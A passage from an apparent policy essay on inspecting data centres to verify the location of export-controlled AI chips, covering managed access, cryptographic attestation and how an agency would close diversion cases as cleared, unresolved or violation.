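A data centre holds its customers' models and data, so its operator may fear that an inspector is a spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar worry through managed access. The inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, shut down computers, and give inspectors access to only a random selection of rooms. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is innocent.

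Checking chips can intrude much less than that, because the inspector needs only a signed reply to a random number he supplies. He can hand over the number on paper, the operator's staff can type it in, and the reply can leave on a new memory stick that both sides have examined, so no inspection equipment touches the network. The reply contains hashes of the firmware and settings, which reveal the versions the operator runs but no customer data.

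A follow-up check may still require staff to interrupt a customer's job to free a server, and an inspector who walks past the racks will learn roughly how many chips the company has. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and accepted inspectors close to sensitive information, but he still wants researchers to develop secure, privacy-preserving methods of inspecting chips before governments need them. A treaty body that also wanted to know what the chips had computed would have a much harder task, because a fresh signature gives no information about past work.

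### Closing the case

A case needs an end date, or an honest operator could remain under suspicion for years. Ninety days seems long enough for every follow-up step, including a visit. By then the agency should record one of three results and tell the operator which.

*Cleared* means the agency has accounted for every chip. For each one, either the chip has signed a fresh challenge from an acceptable place, an inspector has seen the dead chip, or the new holder has confirmed a permitted transfer. Pending shipments go ahead and the silence doesn't affect future licences, though it still counts towards the site's yearly downtime. The agency should reopen the case only on new evidence, such as a reply from near Hong Kong signed by one of the same chips.

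A case is *unresolved* if some chips are still missing and nothing shows where they went, or if a host government blocked the visit. The holder should bear the consequences because he has a duty to account for the chips, but they should be moderate. BIS could refuse licences for more chips than he can show he has, require attestation on every new one and inspect the next delivery. It could lift these limits after a year without further losses, or as soon as he produces the chips. If his government blocked the visit, he should face no fine, but new deliveries would still have to wait.

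*Violation* means that there is positive evidence of diversion, or that the operator himself refused an inspection or tried to deceive the inspectors. Staging replicas counts as a violation even if the inspectors never find the real chips. BIS would deny his pending applications, seek penalties and pass the file to prosecutors, and the exporter would have to stop supplying him. He should be able to see the evidence and appeal.

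The agency can't wait for a court to decide which of the three applies. Prosecutors date the $510 million of shipments in the Super Micro case to April and May 2025, and Liaw's trial will not begin until March 2027. By then a chip with a five-year working life will have spent more than a third of that life with its new owner. The agency has to base its decision on the next licence on the administrative finding, which needs less proof than a conviction and which it can reverse if the operator turns out to be innocent.
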